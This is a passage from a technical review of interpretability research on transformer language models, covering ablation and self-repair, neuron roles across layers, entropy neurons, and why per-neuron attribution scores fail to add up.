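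The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of nine strengths for each name. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other model families tested, including Llama and Mistral. Still, one neuron out of hundreds of thousands can determine which person the model treats as the subject of a question, and scoring each neuron separately can find it. This contradicts any claim that only groups of neurons matter.

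An entity cell writes in the same direction whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace, so later parts of the model have to use the rest of the question to select the right fact. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to distributed circuits.

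## Ablation experiments: what happens when parts are switched off

The case studies of factual recall often judged a neuron by switching it off and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. This test works only if the rest of the model behaves as before, but other components often compensate for the missing neuron, which is called self-repair. A detailed study of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names revealed this problem.

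### The circuit that picks the right name

In the John-and-Mary task from earlier, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small does this. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names. The right name's logit was higher than the other name's in 99.3% of prompts, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all prompts.

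The experiments used mean ablation, which replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removed the head's information about which name occurs twice.

The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Early heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Four heads in the middle of the model carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three "name movers" away from "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

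Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but write a vector that lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

Removing all three name movers shrank the gap by only 5%, although it should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads had started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest are more varied. The negative heads also suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them (head 7 in layer 10) began to promote it.

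Similarly, GPT-2 Small still did the task well when any single MLP layer after the first was switched off, but it failed when all of them were switched off.

However, some effects in the same circuit do add up. The four middle heads carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed or scrambled each signal independently. The resulting gap was close to the sum of the two signals' contributions, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for name. For example, the sum predicts a gap of −3.30 when both signals are reversed, and the measured gap was −3.16.

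### Why single ablations mislead

A made-up example with three heads shows what goes wrong. A name mover adds 3 to the gap. A negative head subtracts 40% of what the name mover adds, or 1.2. A backup head adds 1.5 only when the name mover is off.

| Heads removed | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | |
| Name mover | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Backup | 1.8 | 0 |
| Negative head | 3.0 | +1.2 |
| Name mover and backup | 0 | −1.8 |
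| Name mover and negative head | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| All three | 0 | −1.8 |

Ablating heads one at a time gives the backup head a score of zero. The name mover appears to add only 0.3 to the gap, although it directly contributes 3. The negative head appears to lower the gap by 1.2 regardless of the other heads, but removing it makes no difference once the name mover is gone. The three separate changes add up to a rise of 0.9 in the gap, whereas removing all three heads together lowers it by 1.8.

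We can write the whole table as one formula. Let $M$, $B$ and $N$ be 1 when the name mover, the backup and the negative head are present, and 0 when they are not:

$$\text{gap} = 3M + 1.5B - 1.5MB - 1.2MN$$

The two products are pairwise interactions, so someone could measure them by ablating the heads in pairs and then predict every row. Interactions in real models may not be this simple, judging by the first systematic studies.

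### How much do later parts repair?

McGrath and colleagues, who found that direct effects often exceed total effects, also looked for what caused the difference. They ablated one layer of their Chinchilla model at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer, using 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, when they removed an attention layer, a later one contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which usually suppress the model's top prediction, also suppressed it less.

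In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that favors robustness by randomly switching off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training might occasionally break parts of a network and have the same effect, but they call this conjecture.

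They also describe two simple mechanisms that would hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose an early part adds $x$ to the output. In erasure, a later part always removes whatever the early part added, so the output is zero with or without the early part. In true self-repair, the later part does nothing unless the early part is missing, in which case it supplies $x$ itself. Removing the early part has no total effect in either case.

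In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

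Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later parts of the model sometimes made up for very little of the loss and sometimes for more than all of it, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits and involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number, and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average,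 though they treat the figure as rough.

They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that perform erasure. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. For one late head in the original 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the text. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

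A more speculative explanation is that many heads can do the same job, and each does it only if no earlier head has. In support of this, the backup name movers began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the heads that continue repeated sequences did not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rules.

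### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair looks irregular partly because ablation is an uncontrolled intervention. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact, and the analysis covered the 478 to 598 pairs per model that the model judged correctly. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

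In each model, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that strongly support the right verdict. Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its twin, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the activation it would have for the opposite verdict. The following invented pairs show that the same ablation can change activations by very different amounts.

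| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the true statement | 5 | 4 |
| Activation on the false statement | 1 | 3 |
| Dose on the true statement if we set the neuron to 0 | −1.5 | −7 |
| Dose on the true statement if we set it to 3, its average over many prompts | 0 | −1 |

Mean ablation neutralises the neuron for the first pair, but for the second it makes the neuron signal "false" at full strength. Zeroing pushes the neuron well past the value for the opposite answer in both cases. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. An experimenter who sees only the results would see later parts respond strongly on some prompts and weakly on others, with no obvious reason.

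Ahmad and colleagues therefore set the dose themselves and measured how later units respond. Most of these units are neurons, and the rest are single channels and directions inside attention heads and MLPs. To measure a unit's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its activation on the twin statement, with the core dosed to match, and recorded how much of the verdict margin disappeared. A positive contribution means the unit supports the right verdict.

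They found that contributions follow a simple law:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is a constant and $\gamma$ is the gain, which measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with negative gain is called a counterweight because it opposes the core, while one with positive gain is called a relay because it passes on the core's signal.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, with own = −0.393 and $\gamma$ = −0.398. With the core untouched, the law gives a contribution of −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.79, and the measured value, averaged over true and false statements, is −0.76. So the neuron normally opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0, its predicted contribution rises to −0.39. A standard ablation study would record this rise of 0.40 as self-repair, although the neuron is only opposing a weaker signal and has not switched on. At a dose of −1,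 the law gives about 0.01 and the measured value is 0.04. At doses below −1, the core pushes strongly for the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core helps the right one.

The law does not hold for extreme doses. At −7, it predicts a contribution of 2.39, but the measured value is about 1.6. Ahmad and colleagues apply it only between −1 and 1.

### How well does the law hold?

Of 81 units located after the core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. A reliably nonzero gain means that a unit responds to the core, but the response may not be linear. The high proportion of counterweights depends partly on how Ahmad and colleagues selected the units, since they picked ones whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The base versions of the models showed the same kind of response, so instruction tuning did not create it.

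To test the shape of the response, they fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). This shows that the response is smooth and close to a line, but a slightly curved fit was better, with about a sixth of the squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of the data. The curvature barely changed the estimated gains.

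Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. They varied the dose of two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in the layers above. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. The negative head that had begun to favour "Mary" in the original study had the largest gain, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. This head accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain of all ten. Most of the response therefore came from a negative head reducing its opposition, not from backup heads taking over.

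This doesn't fully explain the original backup result. Wang and colleagues removed three name movers, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed only two, and some backups might respond only when all three are gone. Two heads that closely resemble ordinary name movers had gains too small to distinguish from zero. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their account would not fit a part that is inactive in the normal model and switches on only after an ablation, and that their experiments don't rule out such parts elsewhere.

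Their results don't rule out the rescaling effect either. On the true-or-false task, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units they checked. But they replaced activations instead of deleting them, and replacement need not shrink the residual stream. They say this check does not apply to deletion.

### Interactions that can be measured in pairs

The gain is essentially the pairwise interaction index from the discussion of redundant and conjunctive neurons. It equals a later unit's contribution when the core carries its normal signal minus its contribution when the core is neutral. If the effects of the core and the later unit were additive, the gain would be zero. It is nonzero for 68 of the 81 units, which supports the additivity claim on this task.

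But the interactions are regular enough that a constant and a gain describe most of what each unit does over the normal range of the core neuron's activation. An account that includes pairs could therefore work where a sum of separate scores fails. It might also be computationally feasible if a behaviour has a small core, because each core neuron belongs to fewer than 459,000 of the 105 billion pairs of neurons in Llama 3 8B.

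The weights also help predict a unit's gain, which tends to be larger the more closely the unit's reading weights align with the core neuron's writing vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). The alignment doesn't indicate whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay. Calculating it requires the weights of both the unit and the core neuron, so a method that scores each weight separately would miss it.

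Testing neurons in pairs is not always enough, because some interactions involve three. In Mistral, Ahmad and colleagues gave the two core neurons a dose of −1 or −3, either separately or together. The counterweights' response to the joint dose was larger than the sum of their responses to the separate doses, so the effect of one core neuron on a counterweight depends on the other core neuron. At the largest dose, the joint response was smaller than the sum (1.52 against 1.97). The paper presents the larger-than-additive response as a general finding for low doses, but its figures for Gemma show the opposite. At a dose of −1, the joint response was 0.43, while the separate responses of 0.34 and 0.13 add up to 0.47.

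The name circuit contains another three-part interaction. As the dose changed, the response of the second negative head, in layer 11, fell and then rose. This head depends on the name movers largely through the other negative head. When Ahmad and colleagues dosed the other negative head along with the name movers, the response became nearly straight and the gain grew from −0.07 to −0.27. They had to identify this missing part before the law worked again.

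### How much one or two neurons carry

The same experiments provide evidence against the unit claim. The core is a single neuron in layer 18 in Llama and a pair of neurons in each of the other models. Switching the core to its activation for the opposite verdict removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the verdict margin, summed over the true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because the activations separated true from false statements especially sharply, so looking at neurons one at a time was enough to find them.

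These percentages measure the effect of reversing the core rather than removing it. If a model relied only on its core, reversing the core would reverse the verdict. In Llama, the summed margin would go from 7.78 to −7.78, a loss of 200%. It actually fell to 3.67, a loss of 53%. That is a little over a quarter of the loss expected under complete reliance, so the core carries a little over a quarter of the signal. The margin stayed positive in all four models, so on balance they still favoured the right verdict.

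A quarter is still a lot for one neuron out of nearly half a million, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that behaviour is always spread thinly over many neurons. But the task makes such a neuron unusually easy to find, because it has only two possible answers and the model answers in a single word. The results don't show whether a longer answer would depend on so few neurons.

### What ablation cannot show

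Ablation shows how a damaged model behaves, and the damage may create a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M could raise the right token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. No later attention or MLP layer could have responded, so the rise came entirely from rescaling. Doses between −1 and 1 keep each core neuron's activation between two values it takes on real statements, but the combination of activations can still be unnatural. For example, one neuron can have its value for a false statement while the rest of the model is processing a true one.

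An ablation also can't determine which parts are responsible for a behaviour. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible parts are those that contribute in the intact model or those that would compensate for their loss. The answer depends on the purpose. To explain why the model wrote "Mary" on a particular run, we need the name movers and can leave out backups that did nothing, but to stop the model from completing such sentences, we have to find the backups as well.

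Faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, can miss backup heads. The full circuit found by Wang and colleagues reproduced 87% of the intact model's gap between the two names. A simpler version without backup or negative heads came closer to the intact model, because the name movers were present and so the backups were not needed.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tried only some of them. They found no serious problem when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, one head at a time, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

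## Observation of layers: how neurons' roles change with depth

The backup heads and counterweights in the ablation experiments all come after the part they respond to, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. The first layers start from a vector for the current token, and the last layers must produce a vector that predicts the next token, so we should expect neurons at different depths to do different things. Researchers have checked this by recording when neurons are active and what they write to the residual stream.

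### Early layers: words, phrases and positions

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to its layer's output.

In some early layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated on more than 20 million tokens of text. Many others responded to a single word. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 token detectors in this model, neurons that activate almost exclusively on one to five specific tokens, usually variants of one word ("weather", "Weather"). Over 80% of the detectors write a vector that points away from the token they detect. These detectors remove the current word from the residual stream while adding candidates for the next one.

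Early layers also join the tokens of the many words and names that span more than one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to recognise properties of a text from the activations of a few neurons in Pythia models. They looked for 21 compounds such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of its two words taken separately. Many early neurons seemed to detect a compound, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. However, the sum of the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

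This is good evidence for the unit claim, since the group identifies the phrase but no single member does. It isn't evidence against additivity, because the three activations simply add together. The classifier's success also doesn't prove that later layers use the sum.

The ten position neurons that Voita and colleagues found in the second layer of the smallest OPT model also form a group. Each is active only in certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. The ranges follow the same pattern but are shifted relative to one another, so the ten neurons together cover every position and none is redundant. The larger OPT models have less precise position neurons.

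*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that twelve models join word pieces in the same two steps. A few attention heads in layer 1 carry a weak signal from the previous token to the last piece of the word, and the MLP in that layer combines the signal with the piece's own vector. Most of the joining happens in the first 6–30% of layers. The depth it reaches depends on the model's position encoding, not its size.

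### Middle layers: context

In the middle layers, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found neurons that respond to the overall kind of text, such as French, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron in Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. These context neurons seem to have one meaning each, but the researchers stress that this is very hard to prove, because a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

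Ablating a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B, which has about 524,000. A neuron can therefore have a clear role and still matter little to the model's performance.

Neurons for people and places are harder to assign to one depth. Yona and colleagues found most of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B in the first six layers, whereas researchers who edit facts often target the middle layers. Recognising a name and retrieving facts about it may happen at different depths.

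### Late layers: promoting and suppressing tokens

We can estimate a late neuron's direct effect on every logit from its writing vector, which shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* for five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. They found prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a group of related tokens (for example, years between 1700 and 2050), and suppression neurons, which lower the logits of such a group.

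In all five copies, prediction neurons became common from about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models showed much the same pattern. Neurons in different copies that activated on similar inputs also tended to be at similar depths, which supports a link between role and depth. But only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy had a close match in the others, so most neurons don't have a role this easy to identify across models.

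Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years may be active just before "1970", and a signed attribution score on that prompt would make it look harmful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens make partly independent errors and together give a better estimate. If so, a suppression neuron's value depends on the prediction neurons it offsets.

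### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, combined these observations into four stages, which they call a hypothesis.

| Stage | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model joins nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage if the first layer is missing |
| Feature engineering | It builds up the meaning of each token in context | Classifiers identify word senses best in the middle layers |
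| Prediction ensembling | It turns meanings into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and their share peaks at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | It removes what the prediction no longer needs | Suppression neurons increase, and MLPs write larger vectors |

They also deleted one layer at a time or swapped two adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without any retraining, the altered models mostly kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. However, deleting or moving the first layer made every model's predictions very uncertain, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models.

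Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which counts against a strong form of the additivity claim. If layer 16 worked only on layer 15's output, reversing them should ruin the result. When the order makes little difference, the two layers mostly add their outputs independently. But the test covers only adjacent layers, and a model can tolerate a swap because later layers correct the resulting errors.

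Lad and colleagues also tested whether late neurons form groups. They trained classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons predicted this more accurately than any one neuron, and sometimes more accurately than the model's own top prediction. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can share a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

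### Do newer models have the same stages?

Recent studies agree that early, middle and late layers differ, but disagree about where the boundaries lie and how many there are. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) finds two boundaries in a 36-layer model, at layers 6 and 25. Skipping or repeating a block of layers that straddles the first boundary destroys accuracy, while skipping layers after the second does little harm. This result comes from one model and one benchmark. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes three stages, in which a model converts language into concepts, reasons with them and converts the result back into language. It argues that no single layer is the most important for every task.

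*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of guessing and refining. If we read a prediction from the residual stream in an early layer, the top candidates are mostly very common tokens. Later layers replace them as they add information from the context. On multiple-choice questions, the models identified the possible answers in the first half of their layers and chose one in the second half.

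*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares what neurons read with what they write in 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama 3.1 8B. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron writes roughly the opposite direction. In all 12 models, enrichment neurons were most common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards depletion. In Llama 3.2 3B, about half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write close to a direction they read, compared with a quarter in the whole model.

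In GPT-2, by contrast, depletion neurons occur mostly in early layers, and OPT's token detectors in early layers also remove what they detect. Neuron roles mapped in these older models therefore don't carry over directly to current ones. Gerstner and Schütze worked from the weights alone and had not yet used ablation to test whether the neurons do what their weights suggest.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes that layers in the second half of a model don't build further on the intermediate results of earlier layers. If this is right, adding up effects should work better in late layers than in early ones. But in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), skipping a layer only while Qwen3 models processed the prompt changed their computations when they later generated an answer. Both results can hold, because attention lets the model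 use results it computed at earlier tokens. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found also show that some late neurons depend strongly on earlier ones.

### Entropy neurons: changing confidence without favouring a token

The clearest example of a role that a simple score misses is in the last layer, where Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues noticed a neuron in GPT-2 Medium with very large writing weights and almost no effect on which tokens the model predicts. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is presumably useful. They named it an entropy neuron, after the entropy of a prediction, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible tokens.

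Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 Small, whose unembedding matrix turns a residual stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. They used singular value decomposition to sort the directions in the stream by how strongly this matrix scales them. It scales about a dozen directions almost to zero, so anything a neuron writes there hardly changes any logit. Six neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively in those directions.

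These neurons still affect the output through the final rescaling of the residual stream, which also causes part of self-repair. Adding a large vector in any direction makes the stream longer, so the rescaling shrinks the rest of it more. This moves the logits closer together and makes the prediction less certain.

Suppose, for example, that the stream has three entries. The first becomes the logit for "Paris", the second the logit for "London", and the unembedding matrix ignores the third. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the stream to a length of 7.

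| | Stream | Length | Logits after rescaling | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neuron off | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | 6 and 3 | 95% |
| Entropy neuron on | (6, 3, 6) | 9 | 4.67 and 2.33 | 91% |

The neuron adds 4 to an entry that has zero weight in every logit. This changes the rescaling factor, which lowers the model's confidence by four points without changing the order of the two answers. The usual calculation of a direct effect misses this because it holds the rescaling factor fixed.

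Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the rescaling free to change, to measure the total effect, and once with it frozen, to measure the direct effect. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed greatly for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models also have entropy neurons.

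Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repetition, the model's predictions become very confident, and the activations of several entropy neurons change. When the researchers stopped the activation of one of these, neuron 2378, from rising above its average in the first half, the entropy of the prediction fell by up to 70%. This neuron slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the prediction is confident and wrong. Its activation dropped when the researchers disabled an attention head in layer 5 that continues repeated sequences, which shows that the neuron depends on that head.

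*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides an independent check, using versions of GPT-2 that work without normalisation. Ablating the three strongest confidence neurons changed the loss substantially in the original GPT-2 Medium, but hardly at all in the version without normalisation. The neurons' importance therefore came from their combination with normalisation's rescaling step.

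Attribution methods give these neurons different scores. Their direct-effect scores are close to zero. Wanda gives their writing weights high scores because the weights are large, but it would do so even in a model with no normalisation. A gradient score such as SNIP accounts for the rescaling, so it can detect the neurons' effect. But the gradient changes sign between tokens the model predicts correctly and tokens it gets wrong, so a signed average can hide a neuron that is useful on both.

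The same neurons also complicate the role that Balogh assigned to part of GPT-2 Small's last MLP. Four of Stolfo and colleagues' six entropy neurons are among Balogh's 27. Two of these four, neurons 2123 and 2910, belong to a group of five that Balogh described as pushing the prediction towards very common words, based on the tokens their writing vectors favour. If a neuron writes mainly in directions to which the unembedding matrix hardly responds, a list of its favoured tokens ranks tiny effects. There is better evidence that these two neurons change the model's confidence. That role would also help explain why zeroing the group of five hardly changed perplexity, although Balogh found that the group supplied 54% of the size of the output on the tokens where it is most active.

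### Why different roles make scores hard to add

Entropy neurons act through a rescaling step, while early neurons act mostly through later neurons and heads. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in layer 5 attend to the first token of the text, which is an attention sink. The neuron effectively reduces the head's output, so its effect on the model depends on what the head would otherwise have written.

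In an invented example, neuron D in layer 3 has an activation of 1 after the phrase "social security" and 0 otherwise. Neuron W in layer 30 reads the direction that D writes, has the same activation, and adds 4 to the logit for "benefits".

| Score after "social security" | D (layer 3) | W (layer 30) | Sum | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the logit when it alone is removed | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
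| Direct effect | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

As in the conjunctive pair described earlier, each neuron looks fully responsible, so the sum is twice the real total. With a chain of ten such neurons, the sum would be ten times too large. Direct effects add up correctly here, but they assign zero to D even though nothing happens without it. Shapley values divide the total fairly but don't show the order of the neurons.

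The order matters when someone wants to edit the model, because removing D and removing W can change its behaviour in quite different ways even though both score 4. Suppose that W also responds to a detector for "unemployment", and that D also feeds a late neuron that promotes "number". Removing D would then make the model lose both "benefits" and "number" as predictions after "social security", while removing W would make it lose "benefits" after either "social security" or "unemployment".

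Normalisation makes all the neurons that write to the same stream interact. In the Paris example, suppose another neuron supplies 2 of the 6 in the first entry. If we hold the rescaling fixed in each case, this neuron contributes 2 to the logit for "Paris" when the entropy neuron is off, but only 2 × 7/9 ≈ 1.56 when it is on, even though its own activation and weights are the same. For most pairs of neurons this interaction is tiny, because one neuron barely changes the length of the stream. It matters for neurons that write very large vectors, such as entropy neurons and those behind the super weights.

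A gated neuron multiplies values that earlier neurons help set. For example, a neuron with reading vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) has activation $\mathrm{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$. If an earlier neuron raises $x_2$ from 0 to 3, the activation changes from 0 to $3\,\mathrm{Swish}(x_1)$.

| First entry, $x_1$ | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.6 |

The earlier neuron makes the same contribution in each row, but its effect on the activation ranges from 0 to 8.6. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two reading vectors of most gated neurons are nearly at right angles, as they are here. Two such vectors can both partly match a single concept, here (1, 1), and the neuron's activation is then strongly positive only if both readings agree. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise.

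Gating can reverse a neuron's effect. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B usually reduces the presence of "again" in the residual stream. But when "again" is a plausible next word and only weakly present, the gate becomes slightly negative, and the neuron strengthens it instead. An attribution score averaged over both situations doesn't accurately describe the neuron's effect in either one.

Raw Wanda scores are not comparable across layers, as Si and colleagues pointed out. In all 16 models that Lad and colleagues measured, the vectors that MLPs write grow with depth and are largest in the final layers, so a score based on size will tend to favour late neurons. Researchers can correct for this in several ways, but these do not select the same neurons. Suppose two layers have four neurons each, with these scores, and we want the top four overall.

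| Rule for comparing layers | Chosen from layer 3 (scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 3.4) | Chosen from layer 30 (scores 8, 9, 11, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | 8, 9, 11, 12 |
| Each score divided by its layer's total | 3.4 | 9, 11, 12 |
| Rank within the layer | 0.3, 3.4 | 11, 12 |

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues expressed each neuron's properties as a percentile within its layer so that they could compare layers and models. This works well for finding what is unusual about a neuron. But ranking importance this way gives every layer an equal share of the top places, even if the neurons for a particular behaviour are concentrated in one part of the model.

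This last problem mainly affects scores such as magnitude and Wanda. SNIP and ablation both measure a change in the model's final output, so their scores are in the same units in layer 3 as in layer 30. The other problems also affect SNIP and ablation.

### A shared code and a shared role

Someone defending a single ranking can reply that layers are more alike than this suggests. They all read from and write to the same residual stream, so a direction that represents "Paris" in layer 15 may well represent it in layer 20 too. *Transformer Layers as Painters* reports that middle layers are surprisingly uniform, and that models still work on some kinds of problems when researchers skip middle layers, reorder them or run them in parallel. If the layers use the same directions, perhaps their contributions can be compared directly.

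This reply shows that the same direction stands for the same thing across layers, but not that neurons in different layers do the same thing with it. An enrichment neuron in layer 10 could strengthen the direction for "Paris", while a depletion neuron in layer 30 could remove it. Measuring how strongly each neuron uses that direction would give them similar scores.

Experiments on Qwen3-8B show that this difference matters in practice. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares two ways of finding a redundant layer. One compares the layers' internal vectors for similarity, and the other tests whether one layer can replace another without changing the output. Choosing layer 7 by similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%, while choosing layer 17 by the replacement test raised it by 2.5%. The gap widened when each method selected three layers.

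The reply is more convincing for neighbouring middle layers. Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. When an MLP in the feature-engineering stage moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own original output. Its role depended partly on its position, and it could perform some of its neighbour's function. MLPs in the prediction stage still produced much the same output vectors after the swap, and these were almost at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. A ranking that covers only a few adjacent middle layers is therefore safer than one that also includes the early layers that join words and the final layers that settle the prediction.

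## Searching for circuits: how many neurons does a behaviour need?

We can test any ranking of neurons by keeping the top-ranked ones, switching off everything else, and checking whether the model still behaves as before. A circuit search does this systematically, and the smallest group that preserves the behaviour gives an estimate of how many neurons are needed.

### How a search works

Arora and colleagues, whose grammar circuit came up earlier, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher logit to "have" than to "has". They paired each sentence with a copy whose subject was changed from singular to plural or vice versa, and measured the difference between the logits for the two verb forms. They repeated this procedure for four sentence patterns.

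1. Choose the units, such as every MLP neuron at every token position.
2. Score each unit separately, averaging over 300 sentence pairs.
3. Keep the $k$ units with the highest scores.
4. On 40 new pairs, replace the activation of every other unit with its average.
5. Measure how much of the gap survives, then repeat with a different $k$.

The surviving share is the circuit's faithfulness. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else running. They call the share that survives this completeness, and the ideal value is 0. (Confusingly, the word also names the property of integrated gradients that its scores add up to the total, and the subset test that Wang and colleagues applied to the name circuit.)

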